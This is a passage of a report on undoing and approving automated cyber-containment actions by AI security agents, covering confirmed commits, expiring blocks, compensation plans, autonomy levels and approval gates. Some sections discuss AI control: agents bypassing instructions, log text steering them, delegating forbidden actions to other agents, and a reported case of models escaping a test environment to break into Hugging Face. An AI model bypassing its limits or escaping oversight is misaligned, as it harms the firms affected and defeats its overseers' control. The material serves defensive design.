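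An AI agent may skip the recording step unless other software does it automatically. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design in which the language model can only propose actions and a separate program carries them out. Before that program overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, it saves a complete copy that the model can't alter. A user can restore the copy with one command.

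By default, the program keeps 100 copies and deletes them after 30 days. If each new copy then replaces the oldest, an agent that makes 150 changes in one night will lose the copies from the first 50. A security team would need a higher limit. Fokou tested the program in its default configuration with 280 simulated attacks, and it blocked 98.9 per cent of them. The tests measured blocking, false positives and delay, but not how well the restore command works.

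Few research systems have a command for undoing their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found a way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works. Even that count combines three abilities: correcting the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The last is the rarest. According to the survey, an agent that doesn't record what its actions changed can't undo them later.

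### Prepared commands and improvised ones

In the system that Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe, the agent writes the reversal scripts. The system attaches each script to the analyst's ticket, and the analyst can run it with one click. This is better than having to work out the reversal in the middle of the night. But a language model can make mistakes in a script that nobody notices until the analyst runs it.

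A command that engineers have written and tested in advance is probably safer. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) compared ways for an agent to change a live network with 25 sites. The agent had to add two sites, move two and remove one. It failed in all six attempts with the most basic interface, but succeeded in all six with a prepared interface that treated all the changes as one transaction.

With only six attempts, the true success rate of the prepared interface could be as low as about 61 per cent. The study used one model and didn't separate the effect of the transactions from that of the interface's other engineering. It also found no difference in damage to neighbouring customers. The agents gave up when they got stuck, and the network kept its customers apart whatever the agents did. A prepared command makes a change more likely to work, but it doesn't show whether the agent has chosen the right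 server.

The team should also decide for itself which commands it can reverse. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets tools carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi point out that, under the standard, users should not trust these labels unless they trust whoever supplied them.

### A trial run on a simulated network

Testing an action on a model of the network first protects against self-inflicted outages. In the design by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, a Response Sandbox runs each proposed action on a simplified copy of the network and reports what would fail. This should stop the agent from quarantining the only DNS server, for example.

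The copy shows which machines connect to which. That might not have been enough to predict GitHub's long outage, which came from the way the database software reacted to a lost connection. A model also has to include failover rules and scheduled jobs to predict an outage like that.

*RFC 6241 NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) defines NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices. Some routers and other devices can use it to run a simpler check, which looks for errors in a proposed configuration without applying it. This catches a mistyped rule but not a correctly written rule that blocks the wrong segment.

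Vallabhaneni and colleagues sort actions by how much freedom the agent should have. The agent may look up information without permission. It may carry out a reversible action, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second language model has checked its reasoning. A person must approve disconnecting a host or closing a network segment. The paper contradicts this cautious arrangement elsewhere by requiring a person's approval for every change to the infrastructure.

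The paper reports the system's speed and the accuracy of its verdicts, but no test results for any of these safeguards. The trained policy could choose only between four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, so the tests never included a containment action. The median time of 6.3 seconds doesn't include a trial run in the sandbox either. The paper also describes a reward that penalises disruption to the business, but the reward used in training gave a point for a correct verdict and nothing otherwise.

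A detailed simulation could take too long to run during an attack. The distributor could simulate the likely actions in advance, such as closing each segment at different times of day, and let the agent look up the results. The distributor would have to repeat the simulations whenever the network changed.

### Narrow actions

A narrow action leaves less to repair. If the team blocks one suspicious scanner from the stock database, lifting the block affects only that scanner, and the database keeps a single set of records. The intruder may have another way in, so the team has to keep watching the rest of the segment.

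Many narrow actions can also be harder to reverse than one broad action. An agent may have added forty small rules across six devices during an incident, and an analyst who misses one when removing them will leave a scanner broken for no obvious reason. Tagging all forty rules with the same incident number lets the team find and remove them together.

### A router that reverses its own changes

An expiring action ends by itself after a set time unless someone renews it. Network engineers have long used this method when changing remote routers.

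In a NETCONF confirmed commit, the router applies a change immediately and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds by default. If a confirming command arrives in time, the change becomes permanent. Otherwise the router restores the earlier configuration. The Juniper Networks guide *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* notes that this restores access even if the change itself had cut it off. Because the timer runs on the router, no command has to reach it to undo the change.

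Suppose the distributor's software closes the warehouse segment at 03:00. If the new rule also blocks the software's route to the router, nobody can confirm the change, so the timer reopens the segment at 03:10. Without the timer, a technician might have to drive to the warehouse to reopen it.

If the quarantine works, the software can renew it at 03:08 by sending another confirmed commit. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, this resets the timer if done before the deadline. The software should keep renewing instead of sending the final confirmation, which would make the quarantine permanent.

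The timer has several traps:

- By default, the change also lapses as soon as the management session ends. This helps if the quarantine itself broke the session, but a brief network fault would also let the intruder out. An option called "persist" prevents this and creates a token with which another session can renew or cancel the change. As Kent, in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, a message to the standard's mailing list in 2019, reads the rules, only the timer or a cancel command can then abort it.
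- A router that restarts before the deadline has to restore the earlier configuration. An intruder who can restart the router could therefore end the quarantine early.
- A second confirmed commit can make it unclear what the router will restore. In *Confirmed commit* (2013), another message to the mailing list, an engineer describes setting a value to 20 and then to 30 without confirming either, and asks whether the router should go back to 20 or to the state before both. If the distributor first closes the warehouse and then widens the quarantine, it needs to know whether the timer will undo one step or two. It can find out on a test router.

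The ten-minute default is for router changes and is unrelated to how long a warehouse can stay closed. If a database promotes a replica in the first minute, restoring the router after ten minutes won't merge the two copies of the data.

### Blocks with a lifetime

A system called DOTS uses expiry against a different threat, floods of traffic from many computers at once. The company under attack asks a provider to filter its traffic. *RFC 9132*, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires every request to include a lifetime. It recommends 3,600 seconds, which is long enough that renewing is little trouble and short enough that the filter soon disappears if the company's system crashes. A company may ask for an unlimited lifetime, but the provider may refuse.

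The provider also has to report the lifetime it has granted and the time remaining. By comparison, Microsoft's command to isolate a computer has no duration field, so the distributor would have to schedule the release itself.

To renew a filter, the company repeats its request, changing only the lifetime. The provider must reject the request if anything else differs. This would be a good rule for AI agents as well, because it would prevent an agent from using a routine renewal to widen a block from one scanner to the whole warehouse.

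| | Confirmed commit in NETCONF | Filter in DOTS |
|---|---|---|
| Usual duration | 600 seconds | 3,600 seconds |
| Who keeps the time | The router | The provider |
| Renewal | Can include further changes | Can change only the lifetime |
| If contact is lost | The change lapses at once, unless it is persistent | The filter stays until its lifetime ends |
| After an early release | The old configuration returns at once | The provider may keep filtering for another 120 seconds |

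DOTS also lets a company register a filter in advance that the provider activates only if the company stops responding. The provider then isn't allowed to remove the filter merely because contact has returned.

A router therefore treats silence as a sign that the change was a mistake, while a DOTS provider can assume that the attack has cut the company off. The distributor has to choose between these interpretations for each target. If nobody responds, reopening the cold store's connection is probably safer, provided its controller depends on it, while leaving an office laptop isolated at night does little harm.

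### If the intruder is still there

An intruder who notices that the distributor's blocks last an hour can wait for the automatic release, or attack the computer that sends the renewals so that every block lapses.

The distributor can reduce this risk by making each renewal depend on the evidence at the time. It can apply the earlier threshold formula to each period separately, with the same invented costs for the stock database. Let *C* be the extra cost of the next period if there is no intruder, and *L* the €200,000 loss from releasing the database too early if there is one. Renewing is worthwhile if the chance of an intruder is greater than

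*C* / (*L* + *C*).

| Period | *C* | Chance of an intruder needed |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | €15,000 | 7% |
| Hours 1 to 4 | €85,000 | 30% |
| Hours 4 to 8 | €200,000 | 50% |

A weak alert can justify the first hour of containment but not the next three, so the software or an analyst has to use that hour to find better evidence. The software should phone someone before the time runs out. It should also have a maximum number of renewals, so that a faulty program can't keep renewing a mistaken block for weeks.

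Once containment is in place, an absence of suspicious traffic is poor evidence that an attack has ended. The IETF advises companies that use DOTS to rely on the provider's report, because a working filter also stops the company from seeing the attack. Similarly, an isolated laptop makes no suspicious connections because it can't make any, so an analyst has to look for malware on the laptop itself.

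The release can happen in stages. The distributor could first let the order desk read the stock database, then let it make changes, and reopen the internet connection last. If the database contacts the unknown address again at any stage, the software restores the previous restriction. This takes longer than a full release and requires the team to prepare rules beforehand, but it gives a hidden intruder fewer ways out.

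After a release, the team also needs to avoid switching the block on and off every few minutes. DOTS providers may keep a filter for 120 seconds after the company withdraws it. If the company asks for protection again during that time, the provider may double the period, up to 300 seconds.

### Releasing without overwriting later work

The release must not depend on anything the containment action has cut off, including the analyst's own account. An isolated laptop or network segment can get stuck if the release order has to travel through a closed VPN. The distributor can use a timer on the router, a separate management connection, or someone on site with written instructions. A separate connection also gives an intruder another route, so it should reach only the devices the team needs to control.

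Lifting containment can also undo other people's work. Suppose the team saves the router's configuration at 03:00 and isolates the warehouse network. At 03:20 a network engineer uses the same router to block an address the intruder has been using. If the software restores the saved configuration at 04:00, it reconnects the warehouse but also removes the engineer's block.

Enns warns that a confirmed commit can remove changes from other sessions in this way, and strongly recommends locking the configuration before making the change. A lock is practical for ten minutes, but a four-hour lock would stop the engineer from doing anything on that router, including blocking the intruder's address.

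For longer blocks, the software can compare three versions of the configuration: the one before the action (*S*₀), the one just after it (*S*₁), and the current one (*S*). If *S* = *S*₁, nobody has changed anything since the action, and the software can restore *S*₀. If *S* and *S*₁ differ, it should remove only its own rule and leave the other changes in place. If someone has edited that rule, a person has to decide, as with the text files in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment.

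An AI agent's record of events also has to match the state of the network. As Zhai and colleagues explain, software can always delete the latest part of an agent's context, the text it is working from, but can only partly undo changes to the outside world. If someone deletes the record of the agent isolating the clerk's laptop but leaves the laptop isolated, the agent will carry on as if the laptop were connected. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by restoring the agent's context and its working environment from the same checkpoint, and it keeps a note of what went wrong so that the agent doesn't try it again. This suits an environment that only the agent uses, but on the distributor's network nobody can rewind what the clerk and the haulier have done since the checkpoint.

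### Confirming the effect and checking the service

The team should check the block soon after applying it, in case it has done nothing or cut off too much. They should confirm that the intruder's connection has dropped, that the router still responds, and that no service has failed unexpectedly. A response from the router shows only that the administrator can reach it, not that the warehouse can work.

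After the team releases the block, it needs to test the service itself, because a command that reports success isn't enough. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test for AI agents that look after online services, takes a similar approach. The agent runs a live application with constant simulated traffic while faults arrive without warning. The test checks whether the affected service recovers, whether users notice fewer problems, and whether the repair causes trouble elsewhere.

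After reopening the warehouse, the distributor could send a test order from the office and follow it until it appears on a load list. The team could then compare the two copies of the stock database and look for failed jobs. It needs the list of jobs it recorded at the start because a test order won't reveal a backup that failed overnight.

SRE-Marathon includes a fault only after the system has recovered from it. A security team could likewise let its agent use only containment actions that the team has already reversed on a test system.

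### Keeping a change only if it helps

An agent can also use an undo command to try out several solutions. *STRATUS*, which Chen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses several language-model agents to find and repair faults in cloud services. Kang and colleagues explain that it carries out each repair as a transaction with a checkpoint and keeps a list of the actions taken. It gives the state of the whole system a severity score *v* and keeps the repair only if the system is no worse:

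*v*(after) ≤ *v*(before).

STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud services, has an undo agent that reverses a failed repair so the system can try another. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, reports that STRATUS's success rate in repairing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two benchmarks.

This rule would need changes to work for containment, because a good quarantine deliberately makes a service less healthy, whereas a good repair improves it straight away. If the score measured only the health of the distributor's services, STRATUS would reopen the warehouse after every quarantine, even when the intruder was real.

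A more suitable rule would compare the quarantine's actual effects with those forecast by the simulated network. If the team expected to lose the order desk and the load lists, and only those fail, the quarantine stays. If the telephones fail too, the software reverses the quarantine and alerts someone.

### Making up for effects on other firms

Snapshots can restore only what the distributor controls. Fokou acknowledges that a message to a customer or a request to another firm's service may be impossible to reverse, and says fixed rules should therefore require a person to approve such actions beforehand. Even if the distributor had a perfect record of its API settings from before it blocked the haulier, restoring them wouldn't make the revoked key valid again or persuade the haulier to reconnect.

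For such effects, the distributor can plan compensating actions, as in the saga pattern. If a task fails partway, software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM, a planning system for language models, prepares these actions while drawing up the plan.

The distributor's block on the haulier could look like this:

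| Step, in order | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Revoke the haulier's key | Issue a new key and send a written explanation |
| Hold the load lists in a queue | Send the lists that are still needed |
| Book another haulier for six o'clock | Cancel the booking and pay the fee |

Reversing the order here would cause a second failure. The distributor would cancel the replacement lorries, then try to send the load lists without a working key, and only then issue a new key. If the haulier refused to install it before nine, no lorry would come.

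Undoing steps in reverse order works when each step depends on the one before it. These steps don't, so the team has to write down a separate order for undoing them. It should issue the key, wait until the haulier has connected successfully, send the lists and then cancel the replacement lorries. If the haulier hasn't connected by five, the replacement lorries make the morning's deliveries and the distributor pays for them.

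Compensation also can't erase what other firms have already learned. The haulier knows the distributor suspected it, and the replacement firm has seen some of the shops' addresses. The distributor should consider these effects when deciding whether to block the haulier at all.

### The distributor's three targets

The expiry times below are examples, based on the invented costs used so far.

| Target | Narrowest useful action | Expiry | Undo | What stays lost |
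|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's laptop | Selective isolation that leaves Outlook and Teams working | One hour during the day; at night, when the clerk's shift starts, after an analyst has checked the laptop | Release it and confirm that it has checked in; rerun the failed order job; ask the clerk what is missing | Unsaved text if the laptop had to restart; a delivery that missed the lorry |
| Warehouse segment | Block the suspect scanner and the database's connections to unknown addresses; if that fails, suspend database failover and close the segment | Ten minutes, renewed only on current evidence, with a call to the analyst on duty before the first hour ends | Remove only the team's own rules; restore failover; compare the database copies; follow a test order through to a load list | Sales to shops that bought elsewhere; spoiled food if the cooling stopped |
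| Haulier | Refuse requests for the customer list but keep sending load lists | Twelve hours, with a call to the haulier when its office opens | Lift the rule; after a full block, issue a new key, wait for a successful connection, send the lists and cancel the replacement lorries | Customer data the intruder has already copied; fees and missed deliveries; some of the haulier's trust |

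## Who approves which action, and what limits hold without a person

The distributor knows how far it can undo each of its three actions, but it still has to decide who may order them. At three in the morning, the software could isolate the clerk's laptop on its own, wait for an analyst to approve, or wait for two people to approve. An approval gate holds an action until a named person permits it, and software outside the AI model enforces the gate. Every gate gives an intruder more time and takes some of the approvers' attention, so the distributor should use gates only for the actions that need them.

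### Authority for each action and target

A rule such as "the agent may isolate computers" is too broad, because it covers both the clerk's laptop and the only login server. For each target, the distributor should assess how much depends on it, which effects would remain after it is released, and how much an attacker could do while a person decides. If the distributor can quantify these, the threshold formula gives a rough answer.

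| | Software acts alone | Software acts, then a person confirms | One approver first | Two approvers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host isolation | An office laptop at night | An office laptop during working hours | An ordinary server, or a sixth laptop within an hour | The login server |
| Segment quarantine | Block one scanner's traffic to unknown addresses | Close the warehouse segment for ten minutes at a time, up to an hour, with database failover suspended and the cooling controller still connected | Keep the segment closed after the first hour | Cut off the cooling controller, with an engineer as the second approver |
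| Partner block | Limit how much data the haulier's account can download in an hour | Refuse requests for the customer list for up to twelve hours | Refuse the haulier's mail for an hour, in a way that makes its server try again | Revoke the haulier's key or close its network link |

In the second column, the software acts immediately and calls someone. If nobody confirms the action before its time runs out, it ends.

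The same command can appear in several columns. Closing the warehouse needs approval only after the first hour, because by then lorries are leaving without their goods. Isolating the first laptop needs no approval, but isolating a sixth does, because six alerts in an hour may come from one faulty rule.

An agent may also combine several steps in one response, such as isolating a laptop, resetting its user's password and emailing the haulier. The whole response should then need the strictest approval that any of its steps needs. Otherwise, the agent could carry out a step without the approval it needs by including it in a larger response.

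### A written record that expires

A company can write these decisions down in an autonomy matrix, a table with one row for each kind of response. The matrix uses five levels of autonomy, similar to those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the work |
| 1 | Suggests a response | Carries it out |
| 2 | Carries out the response | Approves it first |
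| 3 | Acts within fixed limits | Decides everything outside them |
| 4 | Acts freely | Checks the log afterwards |

The biggest step is from level 2 to level 3, because at level 3 the AI first acts without anyone's agreement. One agent can have different levels for different actions. The distributor's agent might read logs at level 4, isolate laptops at level 3 and only suggest blocking a partner, at level 1.

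Each row also lists the person who answers for the AI's actions, the people who can approve or reverse them, the harm that could still happen, and the date the permission ends. If nobody renews the row by that date, any permission above level 2 drops to level 2. The AI can keep working, but someone has to approve each action, which soon reminds the company to renew the row. The company should also reopen the decision when there is a new version of the AI model, because the old version's record may not apply to the new one.

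Reversed actions are a useful reason to review a permission early. For example, the distributor could require approval for laptop isolations again after two mistaken ones in three months. That threshold suits a small firm, but a company with a hundred isolations a month would probably reach it even with a very precise detector, so it needs a limit on the share of isolations that are mistaken instead.

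The count includes only mistakes that someone notices. An analyst who releases a laptop also has to record whether the alert was false, because a correct isolation ends with a release too.

Three months without a mistake are weak evidence for giving the AI more freedom. At three isolations a year, the distributor would need almost ten years without a mistake to rule out a precision below 90 per cent, so a trial in audit mode is a faster test.

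### Someone from outside the security team

Blocking a partner needs a second approver who works with that partner. If a distributor is considering blocking a haulier, its security team can judge whether somebody has broken into the haulier's account. But the distributor's transport manager knows, and the security team probably doesn't, that the lorries leave at six, that another haulier needs two hours' notice, and that the contract sets a penalty for suspending the connection.

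The security team may also lean towards blocking, because it would have to answer for a leak of customer data, while the transport department would have to deal with the missed deliveries. The transport manager has the opposite bias and may want to keep the lorries moving at almost any risk. If both must agree, each has to explain the danger that the other tends to underestimate.

The two approvers should answer different questions. The analyst confirms that the evidence is sound, and the transport manager decides whether the business can operate with the block in place and who will call the haulier. If both only looked at the same alert, the second approval would add little, because a misleading alert could fool both of them.

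A company should settle in advance what happens if they disagree. For the haulier, the narrow action can continue while they call a director.

### What an approver needs to see

An approver who gets a call at night has a few minutes to decide and may not have followed the incident. This invented request gives the transport manager enough information to decide whether to block the haulier.

| Part of the request | Example |
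|---|---|
| Exact action | Revoke the haulier's API key now. Nothing else changes. |
| Evidence | The haulier's account downloaded 1,400 customer records between 02:41 and 02:58. It normally downloads one load list a day. The figures come from the distributor's own API log. |
| What depends on it | Load lists for the lorries that leave at 06:00, with deliveries for 38 shops |
| Narrower choice | Refuse the customer list and keep sending load lists. This is already in place. |
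| Undo | The distributor can issue a new key in five minutes, but the haulier may not install it before 09:00. |
| Deadline | 03:30. If nobody answers, the narrower action continues. |

Ordinary software should fill in the action and the dependants on the approval request from the company's records. If the agent writes the whole request, it can repeat a lie that an intruder planted in the logs, and the approver will see only a convincing summary. The evidence should therefore include the original log entries and show who could have written them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance of the six agencies, similarly recommends that developers make agents show where the key parts of their answers came from.

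The approval should cover only the action in the request. If the agent changes the target or the duration, it has to ask again. The agencies describe a system that checks an agent's permissions only at startup and then relies on that result. An intruder who takes over one of the agent's tools can use the old permission for something nobody approved. The distributor's software should therefore check the approval again immediately before it revokes the key.

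### When nobody answers

Suppose each person on call answers within ten minutes four times out of five, independently of the others. If a partner block needs one analyst and one transport manager, both will answer within ten minutes for only 64 per cent of requests. A deputy for each of them raises this to 92 per cent, but about one request in thirteen still lacks an answer from one or both roles. The distributor has to decide beforehand what the software does in those cases.

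The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents stop and pass the problem to a person when uncertain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar approach in Claude Code, its AI programming tool. A classifier blocks commands that look dangerous, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the tool prompts its user. If there is no user, it ends the run.

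A programming tool can usually stop safely when it needs approval, since unfinished code can wait until morning, but if the distributor's agent stops, the intruder carries on. However, if the agent acted whenever nobody answered, the approval requirement would be pointless at night, and an intruder could learn to attack when the approvers are asleep.

The distributor can avoid choosing between these by approving a smaller action in advance. If nobody answers the request about the haulier, the software keeps withholding the customer list and calls the next person. If nobody answers the request to keep the warehouse segment closed, the software reopens it but still blocks the suspect scanner and the database's connections to unknown addresses. The intruder may still get through, so the distributor has to accept that risk when it writes the rule.

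Expel, which runs a security operations centre for other companies, has customers approve full host isolation in advance. They list which computers it may and may not isolate. In Expel's example, a detector flags a server that tried to log in to two others with the same account and then ran a program on one of them. An analyst confirms that an intruder is moving through the network, checks that the customer has approved isolating that group of servers in such cases, and isolates the server. Expel calls this "auto remediation", but an analyst still triggers the isolation.

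Advance approval from the customer saves a telephone call during an incident and still leaves an analyst to judge the alert. But a customer may approve action on a test server in January and start running the payroll on it in June, so the approval should expire after a few months, or as soon as the inventory shows that the server has a new purpose.

An Expel customer can also forbid the isolation of a critical server but allow analysts to stop a suspicious program on it. This keeps the server online. However, stopping a program permanently erases whatever it held in memory, which may include unsaved work or the only trace of the malware.

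### How carefully people approve

An approval gate protects the distributor only if the approver would refuse a bad request. The best recent figures come from programming, where Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97 per cent of the tool's permission requests, compared with 93 per cent in the company's earlier article. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably for harmless commands and a careful user would also have accepted nearly all of them.

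A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment that they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human tester | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's classifier | 937 (89%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They caught six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding a tired person behind a good automatic check would have improved the result by less than one percentage point.

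Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. An analyst who knows what the login server does, and will have to explain an outage, would probably be more careful. But the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a warning for a security operations centre that sends its analysts dozens of requests in a shift.

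Adding a second approver doesn't solve the problem of missed bad requests. If two people each miss 86 per cent of them independently, both will miss about 74 per cent, and if each misses 95 per cent, both will miss about 90 per cent. The second person may pay even less attention after seeing that the first has agreed. Two approvers help when requests are rare and each person has a separate question to answer.

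People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to run individual commands. They may have rejected many of those plans for bad programming, so the gap doesn't show that people judge danger better in a plan than in a single command. Still, it is a reason to ask the distributor's analyst to approve the whole response once instead of approving each of its seven steps.

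Too many approval requests can also lead people to give overly broad permission in advance. Anthropic reports that almost half of active users of the tool's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A security team tired of approving isolations could likewise pre-approve isolating "all servers" when it meant only the test servers.

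The distributor can check its approvers by occasionally sending them a fake request, such as one to isolate the only login server, through a test system that can't carry it out. If several people approve it, the distributor should send fewer requests or improve the information in them before adding more approvers.

### Cloudflare disables its own storage service

On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee took down the company's storage service, R2, for all customers while responding to a complaint about a phishing site hosted there. The employee should have blocked that site but instead disabled the R2 Gateway, the program through which every customer reaches the service (Cloudflare, 2025).

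| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:12 | The employee disables the gateway. |
| 08:14 | All requests to R2 begin to fail. |
| 08:18 | An engineer on call starts investigating. |
| 08:42 | Engineers find the cause. |
| 08:46 | They try to switch the gateway back on, but the administration tool doesn't work because it depends on R2. |
| 08:57 | Another team, with deeper access to the systems, begins to restore the gateway. |
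| 09:13 | R2 works again. |

Cloudflare's engineers took 28 minutes to find the action that caused the outage and another 31 to undo it. They would probably have found it sooner if the system had shown the storage team who had just disabled its gateway. Undoing it took so long because the company had no direct way to do so, and the tool that might have helped relied on the service that was down.

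No data stored in R2 was lost, but other Cloudflare services that relied on it also failed. The service that delivers activity logs to customers ran out of room to hold them while R2 was down and discarded some, which restoring the gateway couldn't recover. Delivery jobs that used R2 lost up to 13.6 per cent of their logs, and other jobs lost up to 4.5 per cent.

Cloudflare planned to require approval from a second person, either a manager or someone on an approved list, whenever an employee wants to go beyond the system's recommended response to a complaint. It also planned to limit such actions to a smaller group of senior staff. But the first change it made was to stop the administration software from disabling any service in Cloudflare's own accounts, whoever asks.

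That fixed rule would have prevented this mistake every time. A second approver might have missed it, particularly if the request showed only an account name and not the customers behind it. The approver is more useful for mistakes that no rule covers. Cloudflare says it wants to rely less on training and procedures and more on controls in its systems.

An AI agent with the same permission could have made the same mistake, although the employee wasn't fighting an intruder and no AI was involved. The case also shows why somebody on duty must be able to reverse any action that the people or software on duty can take. Cloudflare needed a special team to restore the gateway, which an employee could disable during routine work. The distributor can check its arrangements by asking who could release the warehouse at three in the morning, and with which account.

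### Limits outside the model

An instruction never to isolate the login server won't reliably stop an agent from doing so. The agent may misunderstand the instruction, or text in a log may lead it to make an exception. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may also bypass their instructions to reach a goal. They recommend limits the agent can't override, such as lists of forbidden actions in the systems it calls. Agent-Lock's fixed rules are one example.

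The distributor could give its agent an account that can read logs and submit requests but can't change the network. A separate program would hold the credentials for isolating laptops and check each request against the matrix. For a partner block, the agencies' advice on high-impact actions suggests creating the credential only when it is needed. Nothing in the system could then revoke the haulier's key until both approvers agreed. The agencies also say that an agent must not be able to change its own permissions.

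The same program has to check which agent made the original request. If the distributor's investigating agent isn't allowed to close the warehouse, it shouldn't be able to get another agent to do it.

Even these barriers can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models found an unknown flaw in other software that OpenAI used, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. A security agent has a different task, but the case is a reason to monitor the program that enforces the limits and to be able to stop the agent from outside.

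An exclusion list names the targets that automatic containment must leave alone. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* warns that excluding a group of devices also affects Defender's automatic investigations of those devices, so the customer may lose more than containment. The automatic response won't contain an intruder on an excluded machine, and an intruder who gains the Security Administrator role can add more exclusions. The distributor should keep the list short, give each entry an end date, and alert someone whenever the list changes.

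A cap limits how many actions the software can take before a person must approve more. Suppose a faulty rule flags all hundred computers in a warehouse for isolation, and a technician needs ten minutes to restore each one. With a cap of five, the technician can repair the damage in 50 minutes instead of almost 17 hours.

A cap of five isolations an hour still allows forty over an eight-hour night, so the software should also limit how many machines are isolated at once. Defender, the firewall and an AI agent should share one count, because with separate caps of five they could cut off fifteen machines between them.

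Caps also help a real attacker who moves quickly. If ransomware reaches 40 laptops in ten minutes, a cap of five leaves 35 connected. When the software reaches the cap, it should call someone who can raise the cap with one command. In the meantime, it should take a less disruptive action on the other machines, such as blocking file sharing between them.

Other automation can also undo a containment action. According to Microsoft, some companies run a program that regularly checks whether every current employee's account is active. If Defender disables a stolen account, that program may turn it back on during the attack. The program needs to skip accounts that Defender has disabled.

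### What products do by default

Many small security teams will probably keep a product's default settings, so those settings often determine who approves which action. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* describes Charlotte AI, a set of agents for security operations centres. By default, Charlotte AI takes no response actions automatically, and its ready-made agents only provide information, summaries and recommendations. Customers can choose which actions run automatically, under what conditions, and which need a person's approval.

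Microsoft recommends the "Full" setting for automatic attack disruption, under which Defender deals with threats automatically. A customer who wants to opt out of attack disruption must open a support case and explain why. After a customer opts out, Defender still raises alerts but takes no automatic action.

The settings in between are easy to misread. Microsoft says that one of them, "Semi – require approval for all folders", requires approval for all remediation actions. But Microsoft's configuration page also says that the "Semi" level allows attack disruption to start without manual approval.

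The setting names probably refer to the approval Defender needs before it cleans up files, which is separate from containment. An administrator who chooses an approval setting to control every isolation may find that Defender isolates a computer without approval. Only "No automated response" excludes a device group from automatic containment, and Microsoft advises using it for a limited number of devices.

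CrowdStrike and Microsoft are setting defaults for different technologies. CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI uses language models, and customers can build agents with it for many tasks. Microsoft's attack disruption takes a small set of containment actions, and the company claims a precision of at least 99 per cent for the detectors behind them. CrowdStrike says that Charlotte AI's verdicts on alerts match those of its own analysts more than 98 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether isolating a machine would have been a good response.

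If a customer never configures Charlotte AI's responses, the product will summarize an overnight attack well but do nothing to stop it. Defender's recommended setting gives a fast response, but the customer's staff may not know that Defender can act alone, like the analysts who mistook its measures for an intruder's. The distributor should fill in the matrix and then test whether the settings match it before switching either product on.

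### What official texts require and advise

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies. Article 9(4) allows but doesn't require automatic isolation during a cyberattack, stating that their network management "may include implementing automated mechanisms to isolate affected information assets". The article does require them to design their network connections so that they can sever or segment them instantly to stop an attack from spreading, but it doesn't specify who has to give the order.

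Article 9(4) also requires financial companies to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their systems, including changes to security settings. An isolation may count as such a change, and nobody could complete those steps in the two minutes Defender took at QNET. A bank could have its managers approve and test the isolation rule in advance and record each use of it. This seems a sensible reading, but the article doesn't state it explicitly, so a bank should ask its supervisor.

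Article 8 of DORA also requires financial companies to map the links between their systems and document which processes depend on outside technology suppliers. If a bank has done this properly, an approver can see what blocking a partner would stop. Approvers will also need the containment plans required by Article 11, which must suit each type of incident and be ready to activate without delay.

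NIST's incident response guidance, SP 800-61 revision 3, gives organisations more freedom, since it only asks them to consider automatic containment.

The six agencies are stricter about AI agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require a person's approval before an agent carries out a high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They should classify each action by its possible impact, its likelihood and how reversible it is. The Digital Transformation Agency also asks Australian government bodies to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions.

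The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. They say high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. Joint approval by agents is a doubtful safeguard if the agents share the same blind spots, as the two models in Prinos and Brush's laboratory seemed to. A check by fixed software, using records that none of the agents can change, would be more independent.

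In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that AI agents could become a powerful aid to defenders, but it asked for clear approval points for higher-risk activities and for actions that people can review and, where necessary, reverse. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and give agents more freedom only as confidence in them grows. Under the separate guidance for industrial plants, a person should already be involved when AI actively controls machinery.

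This guidance on agents doesn't bind the food distributor, and DORA doesn't cover the company. Under the six agencies' advice, it can probably let an agent isolate the clerk's laptop for an hour at night if it has already classified that action as low-impact. Closing the warehouse segment is harder to justify, even for ten minutes, because a mistake would stop most of the business. The distributor could let a fixed rule it has tested close the segment, but require one person's approval whenever an AI agent proposes closing it.
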